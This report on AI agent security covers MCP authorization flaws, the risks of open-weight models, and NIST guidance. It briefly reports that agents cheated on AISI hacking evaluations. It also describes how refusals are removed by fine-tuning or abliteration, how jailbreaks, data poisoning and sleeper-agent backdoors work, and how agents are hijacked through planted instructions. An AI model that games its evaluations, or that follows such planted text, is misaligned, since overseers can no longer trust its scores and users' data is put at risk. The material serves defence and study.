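A confused deputy is a program that has authority of its own and uses it for the wrong party. An MCP server can become one when it acts as a go-between for another company's service. Suppose a server connects many clients to an online document store and uses a single fixed identity with the store. Once a user has approved that identity, the store may skip the approval step for later requests. A stranger's client could then register with the server and use an approval that the user gave for something else.

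MCP requires the go-between to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding the request to the other company.

The GitHub theft was a confused deputy in a wider sense, since a stranger's bug report led the agent to use the owner's rights. No consent rule would have stopped it, because the owner had approved the client that made the calls. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to access systems that verify an identity once and then ignore what the data is, who will receive it and why. As a reference design for further research, they propose a separate program beside each agent that checks all three for every outgoing message.

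| Problem | What MCP requires | What the harness or operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| A token for one server reaches another | The receiving server must refuse it | Use an authorization server that supports audiences |
| A go-between acts for an unapproved client | Consent for each new client | Show the user clearly who is asking |
| A description contains instructions | No authorization rule applies | Vet servers, detect changes, limit data |
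| A bug report or web page steers an approved client | No authorization rule applies | Separate private data from outside text, control egress |
| A local server misuses the user's files | The web authorization flow does not apply | Run the server in a sandbox |

The July 2026 version makes some of this outside enforcement easier. A remote request must now include the tool's name in its header, so a company's gateway can block a particular tool without reading the message body. The gateway would still have to read the body to inspect what the agent is sending.

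### Compliance on the public internet

Zhou and colleagues published the best recent measurement of deployed MCP servers in May 2026. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems, contacted each one and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers. A manual check of 100 of these found only one that was not an MCP server.

| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
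| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database that had gone online without a login and exposed more than 5,000 records, including names and home addresses.

They then tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. On 114 servers, a stranger could register a client and have users' login codes sent to any address. On 81, a client could skip PKCE or use a weak form of it. On 72, the approval page didn't show where the code would go, so users had little chance of noticing fraud.

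The 119 servers were not a random sample, because the researchers needed ones with open registration that outsiders could test. This excluded servers behind strict company controls. The most common flaw can occur only where registration is open, so the result doesn't show that all 2,428 OAuth servers are flawed. Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether servers check a token's audience, so the study doesn't show how many payroll servers would refuse a calendar token.

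Padilla, an independent researcher, tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that a higher share, 91.8%, had no OAuth. Servers can use fixed keys instead, so this figure doesn't measure how many are open to everyone. In the larger study, about 70% had no OAuth but only about 41% had no protection. More worryingly, Padilla also tested the tools themselves and found 68 vulnerabilities, including ways to reach a server's database or internal network. A server could have these vulnerabilities even if it handled tokens perfectly.

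Hosting companies can do more to secure MCP servers than the specification does. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* found that none of the servers on the hosting platform Smithery allowed access without a login, while 35% of those hosted elsewhere did. Smithery puts its own OAuth gateway in front of every server, so operators don't have to set up this protection themselves. The 35% is a rough figure because it represents only seven servers.

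### The Agentic AI Foundation

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes the foundation as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project, and the payments company Block contributed its agent, goose.

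The Agentic AI Foundation's eight founding Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each paid $350,000, according to The Stack, for influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new projects. Each also has one seat on the foundation's Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for admitting projects. Another 97 organisations joined the foundation in early 2026.

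The committee's stated task concerns new projects, so a Platinum seat does not by itself bring a vote on MCP's clauses, which MCP's maintainers decide. Anyone can write a proposal, but it needs a sponsor to take it through drafting and review (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Above them are the Lead Maintainers, who can veto any decision and who appoint and remove Core Maintainers. MCP's governance page calls this role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking open-source term, and says the holders are expected to explain their reasoning in public.

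The Model Context Protocol governance proposal named Justin Spahr-Summers and David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic, as Lead Maintainers. The position is reserved for founders and passes to others only by succession. Anthropic gave up ownership, but the final say stayed with people who had built the protocol there. They hold that power personally, so a founder who left Anthropic could presumably keep it.

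Large members have other ways to influence the protocol. They can pay engineers to write proposals and code, as Amazon did with an extension for long-running tasks. They also run the applications that most users have, so a clause that Microsoft or OpenAI declined to implement would have little effect. The maintainers' priorities affect everyone else, because proposals outside the roadmap wait longer for review.

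### Working code and optional clauses

Supporters of setting norms through protocols can point to MCP's speed. In under eight months, its maintainers went from having no authentication rules to requiring audience checks for servers that use authorization. OAuth 2.1, the framework they chose, is still an IETF draft. SDKs in four programming languages supported the July 2026 version on the day it came out, so developers could adopt the new rules by updating a library and adapting their code.

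Zhou and colleagues blame many of the flaws on the specification changing faster than server operators could keep up. The maintainers have since promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. That gives operators time, but it also keeps weak features in use. Open registration, the source of the most common flaw in the study, still works in the current version of the specification.

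Critics also object to the optional clauses. These clauses make sense for some servers, since one that offers public weather data needs no login and a local one has no web address to protect. A rule could instead require authorization wherever a server handles private data or can make changes. The protocol provides no way to identify those servers, so a company would have to enforce the rule through its gateway or its contracts.

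The lack of a conformity check is harder to answer, because working code is good evidence that two programs can communicate but little evidence that either would reject a bad request. If a server gets the message format wrong, the connection fails and somebody fixes it. But a payroll server that never checks whether access tokens were issued for it still works with every legitimate client, so the flaw goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

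The Model Context Protocol project now finalises a change to the protocol's behaviour only when its test suite covers the change's requirements or records why one is left out. Carleton (2026), an Anthropic engineer who presented the tests at a conference in September, said the July version of the protocol was the first to require them and introduced a hosted service for testing deployed clients and servers. Maintainers can also apply to have their SDKs rated, and security problems in top-tier SDKs must be dealt with within seven days.

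In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the specification with the code of two official SDKs and confirmed 13 gaps in the Python version and 19 in the TypeScript one. The official tests had missed these gaps, since both SDKs passed all 42 of the checks that applied. For example, the Python SDK accepted 1001 for a value that the specification limits to between 0 and 1. The researchers also sent two malformed web addresses to 32 public servers whose owners had agreed to the test, and all 32 accepted both.

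Most of these gaps are missing format checks, which are much less serious than the theft of a salary record. The SDKs were also releases from before the July redesign. But servers inherit such gaps from the SDK they are built on, so one fix in an SDK can reach thousands of servers. An audience check in an SDK can reach as many, provided that the SDK performs it by default and the operator has turned authorization on.

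The current rules also assume that a person is present to approve access in a browser. Many agents now run unattended on servers or pass part of a task to other agents. The roadmap makes agent identity a priority, and NIST and OWASP are also working on it. Until the maintainers finish their work, an unattended agent will often depend on a long-lived key that somebody has pasted into its settings.

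## DeepSeek, GLM and gpt-oss: the risks of running downloaded models

An operator can run an agent on a downloaded open-weight model instead of renting a closed one. Popular open-weight models from Chinese companies include DeepSeek's models, GLM from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), and Kimi from Moonshot AI. OpenAI released its own, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

Running a downloaded model carries several risks. Anyone can train away the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall a release or repair the copies. The weights can contain hidden behaviour, and the file that holds them can contain harmful code. The operator also takes over the monitoring and server security that a closed model's provider would handle.

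### Removing a model's refusals

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by adjusting its weights until it usually declines them. Someone who has the weights can reverse this by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on examples of compliance. Another method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity most closely linked to refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

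Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anthropic made an abliterated version of the model, which had weaker refusals but could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) puts the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing. The report has a political purpose because it argues for American alternatives, but researchers without a stake in that argument also consider refusal training easy to reverse.

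An attacker may not need to change the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the unmodified model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In 2025, Cisco found a similar weakness in open-weight models from seven developers, including the smaller gpt-oss model. ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show 'profound susceptibility'* reports that attacks spread over several messages succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model.

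Operators can also weaken refusals by accident. Researchers showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless material can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records therefore can't assume that the developer's safety results still apply.

### Safeguards that resist modification

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how much harm a modified version could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how the company's researchers played a well-funded attacker and fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises.

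The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time but did not advance the state of the art much. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish the weights.

This kind of study estimates what the public will have once somebody has modified a model. That is the right question for a developer about to publish one, but answering it does not make the model harder to modify. The study's obvious weakness is that OpenAI was judging its own product. Comparing a model with those already available also makes each release easier to justify as the available models improve.

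A developer can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, also from August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other institutions trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the total training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after training.

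A filtered model could still use dangerous information that appeared in its prompt, and an agent with a search tool can look up such information itself. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because much of the knowledge a model needs to attack software also makes it a good programmer.

*TamperBench* (2026) tested the protections more systematically, putting 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of modification and adjusting each attack to each model. The most damaging was usually fine-tuning that taught the model to respond to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Triplet, a training method, held up best among the defences applied after a model's initial training. But nobody has shown that such a method protects a leading model against a determined attacker, and Anthropic's experience with GLM-5.3 suggests that the models people download have little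 resistance to tampering.

### Why a release is permanent

The provider of a closed model can respond to misuse by adding a filter, suspending accounts or withdrawing the model. The change reaches every user at once. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, because people can copy the model and run it on private systems that nobody monitors.

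The developer can publish a corrected model, but each operator has to learn about it, test it and install it. An operator who fine-tuned the old version has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new one, and an attacker can keep using the old version.

Even finding the copies is difficult. The House Committee on Homeland Security points out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. A business that bought a customer-service tool containing GLM-5.2 might therefore not know that a warning about the model applies to it. The committee says replacing such models can take months.

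### The gap in hacking ability

A release is permanent, so how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones matters. Until they do, companies can use the best closed models to find and fix their own security weaknesses, while the developers of those models can still restrict attackers' use of them.

AISI estimated this gap for cybersecurity in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found that they performed like leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

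The estimate combines two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program, with five attempts at each. The other is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Separate tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
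| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models at hacking even at its release, so V4-Pro was more than 7 months behind the leaders on the long attack.

AISI also considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The ranges had no defenders, security software or penalties for setting off alarms. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to get the best from them. The figures apply only to cybersecurity, and AISI warns that they don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

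CAISI, an American institute within NIST, reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also places the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. But the gap depends on what an evaluator measures. In May, CAISI had put V4-Pro about eight months behind across five fields and reported that Chinese models were falling further back. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap.

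Newer open-weight models have improved quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It never exploited a software flaw to run code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so for about half of the 41 flaws tested.

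GLM-5.3 followed in August. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's code in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

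Closed models have also improved since July, so an estimate from that month can't show how far behind the open-weight models are now. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a much better protected simulated network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the caveats, including that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and that no security team was defending the network.

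### Pickle and Safetensors

Python programmers have long saved data with pickle, a format built into the language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Python runs these instructions when it loads the file, so a file written by an attacker can run a program with the user's permissions before the model generates any text.

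For years, people shared models as pickle files because PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, saved weights in that format. In early 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, most of them in PyTorch's format.

Hugging Face developed Safetensors to avoid the problem. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists each block of numbers with its type, dimensions and position in the file. The numbers follow. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, so the format has no place for executable instructions. Trail of Bits, the company that later audited OpenClaw, examined the Safetensors library in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

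PyTorch has also become safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has accepted only a restricted set of instructions from a pickle file by default. But restricting a dangerous format is harder than using a simple one. A flaw in earlier versions let a malicious file run code even when the user had turned the restrictions on.

Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. Some models come with separate Python code, which common loading software will run if the user permits it. That code has the same access as any other program the user starts. The format also does not show who made a file or how the model will behave.

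### Backdoors in the weights

A model in a safe file can still have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs but add a security hole when the input contains a particular company's name. The developer could plant a backdoor, and so could someone who modifies the model before passing it on. An outsider could plant one by publishing documents that the developer later collects as training data.

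Outsiders may need few documents to poison a model. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

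The experiment suggests that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays about the same for larger models. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and does little damage. The experiment did not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach a subtle behaviour, such as writing insecure code, or to poison models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and the developer's later training may weaken the effect.

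Closed models can be poisoned in the same way, but the operator of an open-weight model can search the weights for a backdoor, although the available tools are limited. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the input that triggers the backdoor. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's researchers found that standard safety training failed to remove backdoors they had planted.

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether the model reacts to them in ways typical of a trigger. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open-weight ones. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it could miss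 a backdoor that makes a model write varied but insecure code. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is clean.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 tested the model's abilities, its refusals and its resistance to planted instructions. These tests would reveal a backdoor only by luck, so the results neither support nor rule out the suspicion, common in Washington, that a Chinese developer might hide one in a model.

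### Model servers exposed to the internet

To run a model, an operator needs a program that loads the weights and answers requests from the harness. Ollama is popular with individuals and small companies. It normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on and does not ask for a login. If the operator changes the network setting so that colleagues can use the model, strangers may be able to use it too.

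In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. A stranger could use such a server's processors, for instance to write spam, and the owner would pay for the electricity. Ollama's interface also lets a caller delete models or add new ones.

The total covers 293 days of scanning, so the number of servers online at any one time was much lower. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of the servers offered models that could call tools, but these models can't take actions for a stranger unless a harness carries out the calls. The danger is greater if the operator has also exposed the harness.

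Noticing this kind of abuse is also the operator's job, so it has to set up logs and assign someone to read them.

### Resistance to planted instructions

The operator also has to find out how well a downloaded model resists indirect prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking.

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which made the problem widely known, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American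 models.

The American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so the evaluation did not simply compare open models with closed ones. The government had told CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the result as proof of American dominance. The models tested are now several generations old.

GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks that hid instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries, and none of them hijacked the model. CAISI then used an automated system that kept revising its attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

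The comparison with closed models was also uneven, because CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Part of the difference may therefore come from protections that an operator could add. Still, this setup reflects what people get when they download a model.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how a request was worded. It declined most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step. CAISI adds that such results show only how easily people can misuse a model through prompts, since anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals altogether.

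Differences between models remained large at the end of 2026. In December, the security company Gray Swan started a public tracker that tests whether planted instructions can compromise a model within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of compromise, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan developed many of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, but favouritism is unlikely to explain these results because Nvidia's model did worst.

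Open-weight models generally did worse, but GLM-5.2's results suggest that training matters more than whether the weights are public. An operator can choose a more resistant model but still needs limits outside the model, since people found successful attacks against even the best closed ones.

### What operators gain

Access to the weights lets outsiders examine a model directly. Microsoft's scanner, for example, works only for someone who has the model's files. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. Researchers can also repeat each other's experiments on the same model, whereas users of a closed service must rely mostly on its developer's account of the model.

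Keeping data in-house is an equally practical advantage. A coding agent sends large amounts of private code to its model, along with any passwords the code contains. If the model runs on the company's own servers, none of this has to go to a model provider. Hospitals, banks and government agencies may be unable to use an agent otherwise. The agent can still leak data through its tools, so the operator also needs egress control.

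A downloaded model also stays the same until its operator changes it, because the developer cannot recall or alter the copy. The provider of a closed model may change or retire it, so an agent that passed a security test in March may behave differently in April. The operator of a downloaded model can test a new version alongside the old one and switch when ready. If something goes wrong, an investigator can rerun the same model to study what happened.

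The operator is also less dependent on one supplier. No provider can raise the price of a copy the operator already has, close the operator's account or refuse a type of work. This can matter in an emergency. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 when it responded to its July 2026 break-in. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so an operator without suitable hardware can move between them. The House Committee on Homeland Security warns of a different dependence, because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This requirement affects access to future versions more than the use of existing copies.

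Defenders can also use a model's hacking ability. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 together with a service that searches code for vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges that defenders can benefit. A small software project that can't get access to a restricted closed model can check its code with an open one, but it has to do so before attackers use the same model on that code.

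### Controls before and after release

The table separates what an operator can do about each risk from what only the developer can do before publishing the weights.

| Risk | The operator | The developer, before release |
|---|---|---|
| People train away the safeguards | Limit the agent's tools and data so that safety doesn't depend on refusals; repeat safety tests after fine-tuning | Filter dangerous material out of the training data; fine-tune a copy for the worst case and decide whether to publish |
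| Nobody can recall the model | Keep a list of models in use, including those inside purchased products; have a tested replacement | Give the model to a small group first and correct what they find |
| The file or weights hide something | Use Safetensors; refuse extra code; load new models in a sandbox without network access; scan for backdoors | Check and record the sources of training data; sign the files |
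| The operator runs the server | Require a login; keep the server off the public internet; install updates; keep logs and read them | Nothing that binds the operator |

An operator should download model weights from the original developer's page where possible and record the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing fingerprints before each use shows whether the weights have changed since the operator tested them, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start.

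The limits on the agent deserve the most effort because they reduce several of the risks at once. If a backdoor makes a downloaded model try to send out private files, a harness that allows connections only to an internal code store keeps those files from reaching the attacker. The same limit helps if the model follows a planted instruction. It does less against deliberately insecure code from the model, which a person or a separate program has to catch in review.

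The most useful time for a developer to act is between finishing a model and publishing it, when it can still change or withhold the model. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing and first gave it only to trusted partners. Yet by late September, outsiders had the weights and Anthropic was bypassing the safeguards with simple techniques, so two weeks had evidently not been enough to fix them. Z.ai had no legal duty to wait in the United States, where the government's voluntary testing programme leaves out Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

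## NIST and OWASP: government guidance and volunteer checklists for agents

Published guidance can help operators choose protections for agents they build on downloaded models, and help companies judge the protections in finished agents they buy. In the United States, most official advice comes from NIST, a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement methods and security guidance. The best-known checklist for agents comes from OWASP, whose contributors are mostly volunteers.

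### The American institute and its names

NIST's institute for testing AI has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the commerce secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role was more or less unchanged. In September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By late November, the institute had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties under that name.

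CAISI helps write security guidelines, assists industry with voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It also has to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A foreign government may therefore trust its test results more than its advice on which standards to adopt.

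### Red-teaming ChatGPT Agent

The institute can't order a company to repair a product, but it can find faults and report them, as it did in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had just released. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent had a browser on a remote computer, a terminal (a window for typed commands) with limited network access, and connections to services such as Google Drive. Users could also log in to websites in that browser and have the agent work there for them. The agent could therefore read private data, read untrusted pages, and communicate with the outside world, which is the combination Willison warns against.

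OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI's team tested the agent. The team had early access, which helped it understand the design, and later attacked the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

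Both were conventional software flaws, and CAISI at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack (indirect prompt injection). The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

The account comes from OpenAI, which does not say how many attempts the success rate is based on. Even so, a rate near 50% is serious for a repeatable attack. OpenAI could fix the product quickly because it ran the service itself. If people had installed the harness on their own computers, each person would have had to update it.

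The UK's AISI worked with OpenAI in a similar way from May 2025, but on protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Some were configuration errors in the surrounding software that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, and retraining the main model would not have fixed them. Real attackers don't have this access, so the exercise was better at finding weaknesses than at estimating how often attackers would succeed.

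### From tests to guidance

Tests like these also show that evaluators need attacks written for the agent they are testing. In January 2025, the American institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an experiment with the AgentDojo benchmark and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for this agent, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues later confirmed the need for tailored attacks by testing 12 defences.

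The ChatGPT Agent test also showed that evaluators need to attack the model and the harness together. A software tester who looked only at the two flaws might have given them low priority, as CAISI nearly did, and someone testing only the model would not have found them.

CAISI issued a request for information on 12 January 2026, according to CADE Project's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*. CAISI asked companies, researchers and security specialists for evidence on which threats are specific to agents, how well existing security practice applies to them, how to measure an agent's security, and how to limit and monitor an agent after deployment. Comments closed on 9 March.

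The request focused on three sources of harm. An agent may read hostile material, as in indirect prompt injection, or somebody may have compromised its model, for instance by poisoning the training data. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by pursuing a badly specified goal or by following its instructions literally in a way nobody wanted. CAISI acknowledged conventional flaws, such as faulty login checks, but did not focus on them. Separating conventional flaws from agent-specific ones makes the work easier to organise, but the attack on ChatGPT Agent needed both.

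MeriTalk quotes CAISI's warning that unchecked security risks may "undermine consumer confidence". The same commercial concern runs through the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched on 17 February. Its declared purpose is to have people adopt agents widely and with confidence. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three strands:

- **Standards.** NIST holds meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It also promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
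- **Protocols.** NIST tries to remove obstacles to agents working together through open protocols. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, pays for security work on open-source projects, including agent protocols.
- **Research.** NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and develops security tests that protocol designers and buyers can use.

According to the announcement, which Quality Digest reprinted, research and guidelines would follow in the coming months. The initiative is a programme of work and sets no requirements for harnesses. It leaves the technical rules to industry and to open-source maintainers, such as those of MCP. This makes sense where the maintainers know the software best, but they may prefer to leave burdensome protections optional.

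Buyers can use NIST's test results even if no standard is based on them. NIST has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, evaluate models being procured for USAi, the government's shared AI service. A developer could lose a sale if its model does poorly in these evaluations.

However, test results are useful only if the agent did not cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. An agent that finds a shortcut to the answer may score highly without having the skill the test was meant to measure. If guidance is based on scores, someone therefore needs to read the record of how the agent got them.

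### Agent identity

An online service needs to know whether a request comes from a person or from an agent acting for that person. Suppose Leila asks an agent to upload her travel receipts to her employer's accounting service.

If the agent uses Leila's password or her open browser session, the service can't distinguish the agent from her. It therefore can't give the agent fewer rights than she has, and its log will record that she uploaded the receipts. If someone hijacks the agent, the firm may have to lock Leila out to stop it. The ChatGPT Agent flaws were dangerous partly because the agent worked in the user's logged-in sessions, where a website would have had trouble telling an attacker from the user.

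The firm could instead give the agent its own account. The service could then identify the agent but not the employee who made the request. If the agent serves the whole office, its account also needs access to everyone's expenses. One employee might then trick the agent into revealing another's expenses, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

Delegation keeps the two identities separate. OAuth has an extension for this, RFC 8693, in which a program exchanges one credential for a new token that can name two parties. The subject is the person on whose behalf the program acts, and the actor is the program. RFC 8693 distinguishes this from impersonation, in which the token names only the subject. Leila's agent might receive a token with these contents:

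| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Leila |
| Actor | The expense agent |
| Audience | The accounting service |
| Scope | Upload receipts |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |

The accounting service checks the token's signature, audience, scope and expiry time, then logs that the agent uploaded a receipt for Leila. Leila may also be allowed to approve payments, but the agent can't use this token to do so. If the agent misbehaves, the firm can stop issuing tokens to it without interrupting Leila's work.

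If the expense agent passes the job to a second agent, a new token can name the second agent as the current actor and keep the first in its history. Under RFC 8693, services should use only the current actor when deciding on access and treat earlier actors as information. An investigator could still trace the request, but the service would not automatically refuse a job because an untrustworthy agent had handled it earlier.

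The server that issues these tokens must also verify that the program asking for one is the expense agent. If the only proof is a long-lived key, anyone who copies it can pose as the agent. An open specification called SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids this. In a typical installation, an administrator registers details that identify the genuine program, such as which system account runs it. A trusted helper on the machine gets the requesting program's details from the operating system and compares them with the registration. If they match, the program receives a signed identity document, which often expires within an hour and renews automatically.

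SPIFFE establishes which program is making a request, and the OAuth token records what it may do and for whom. Short credential lifetimes help mainly against theft, because a copied credential soon stops working, and do much less against hijacking. If planted text in a receipt makes Leila's agent upload a false claim, the agent is still the genuine program with a valid token that permits the upload, so someone would have to notice the false claim itself.

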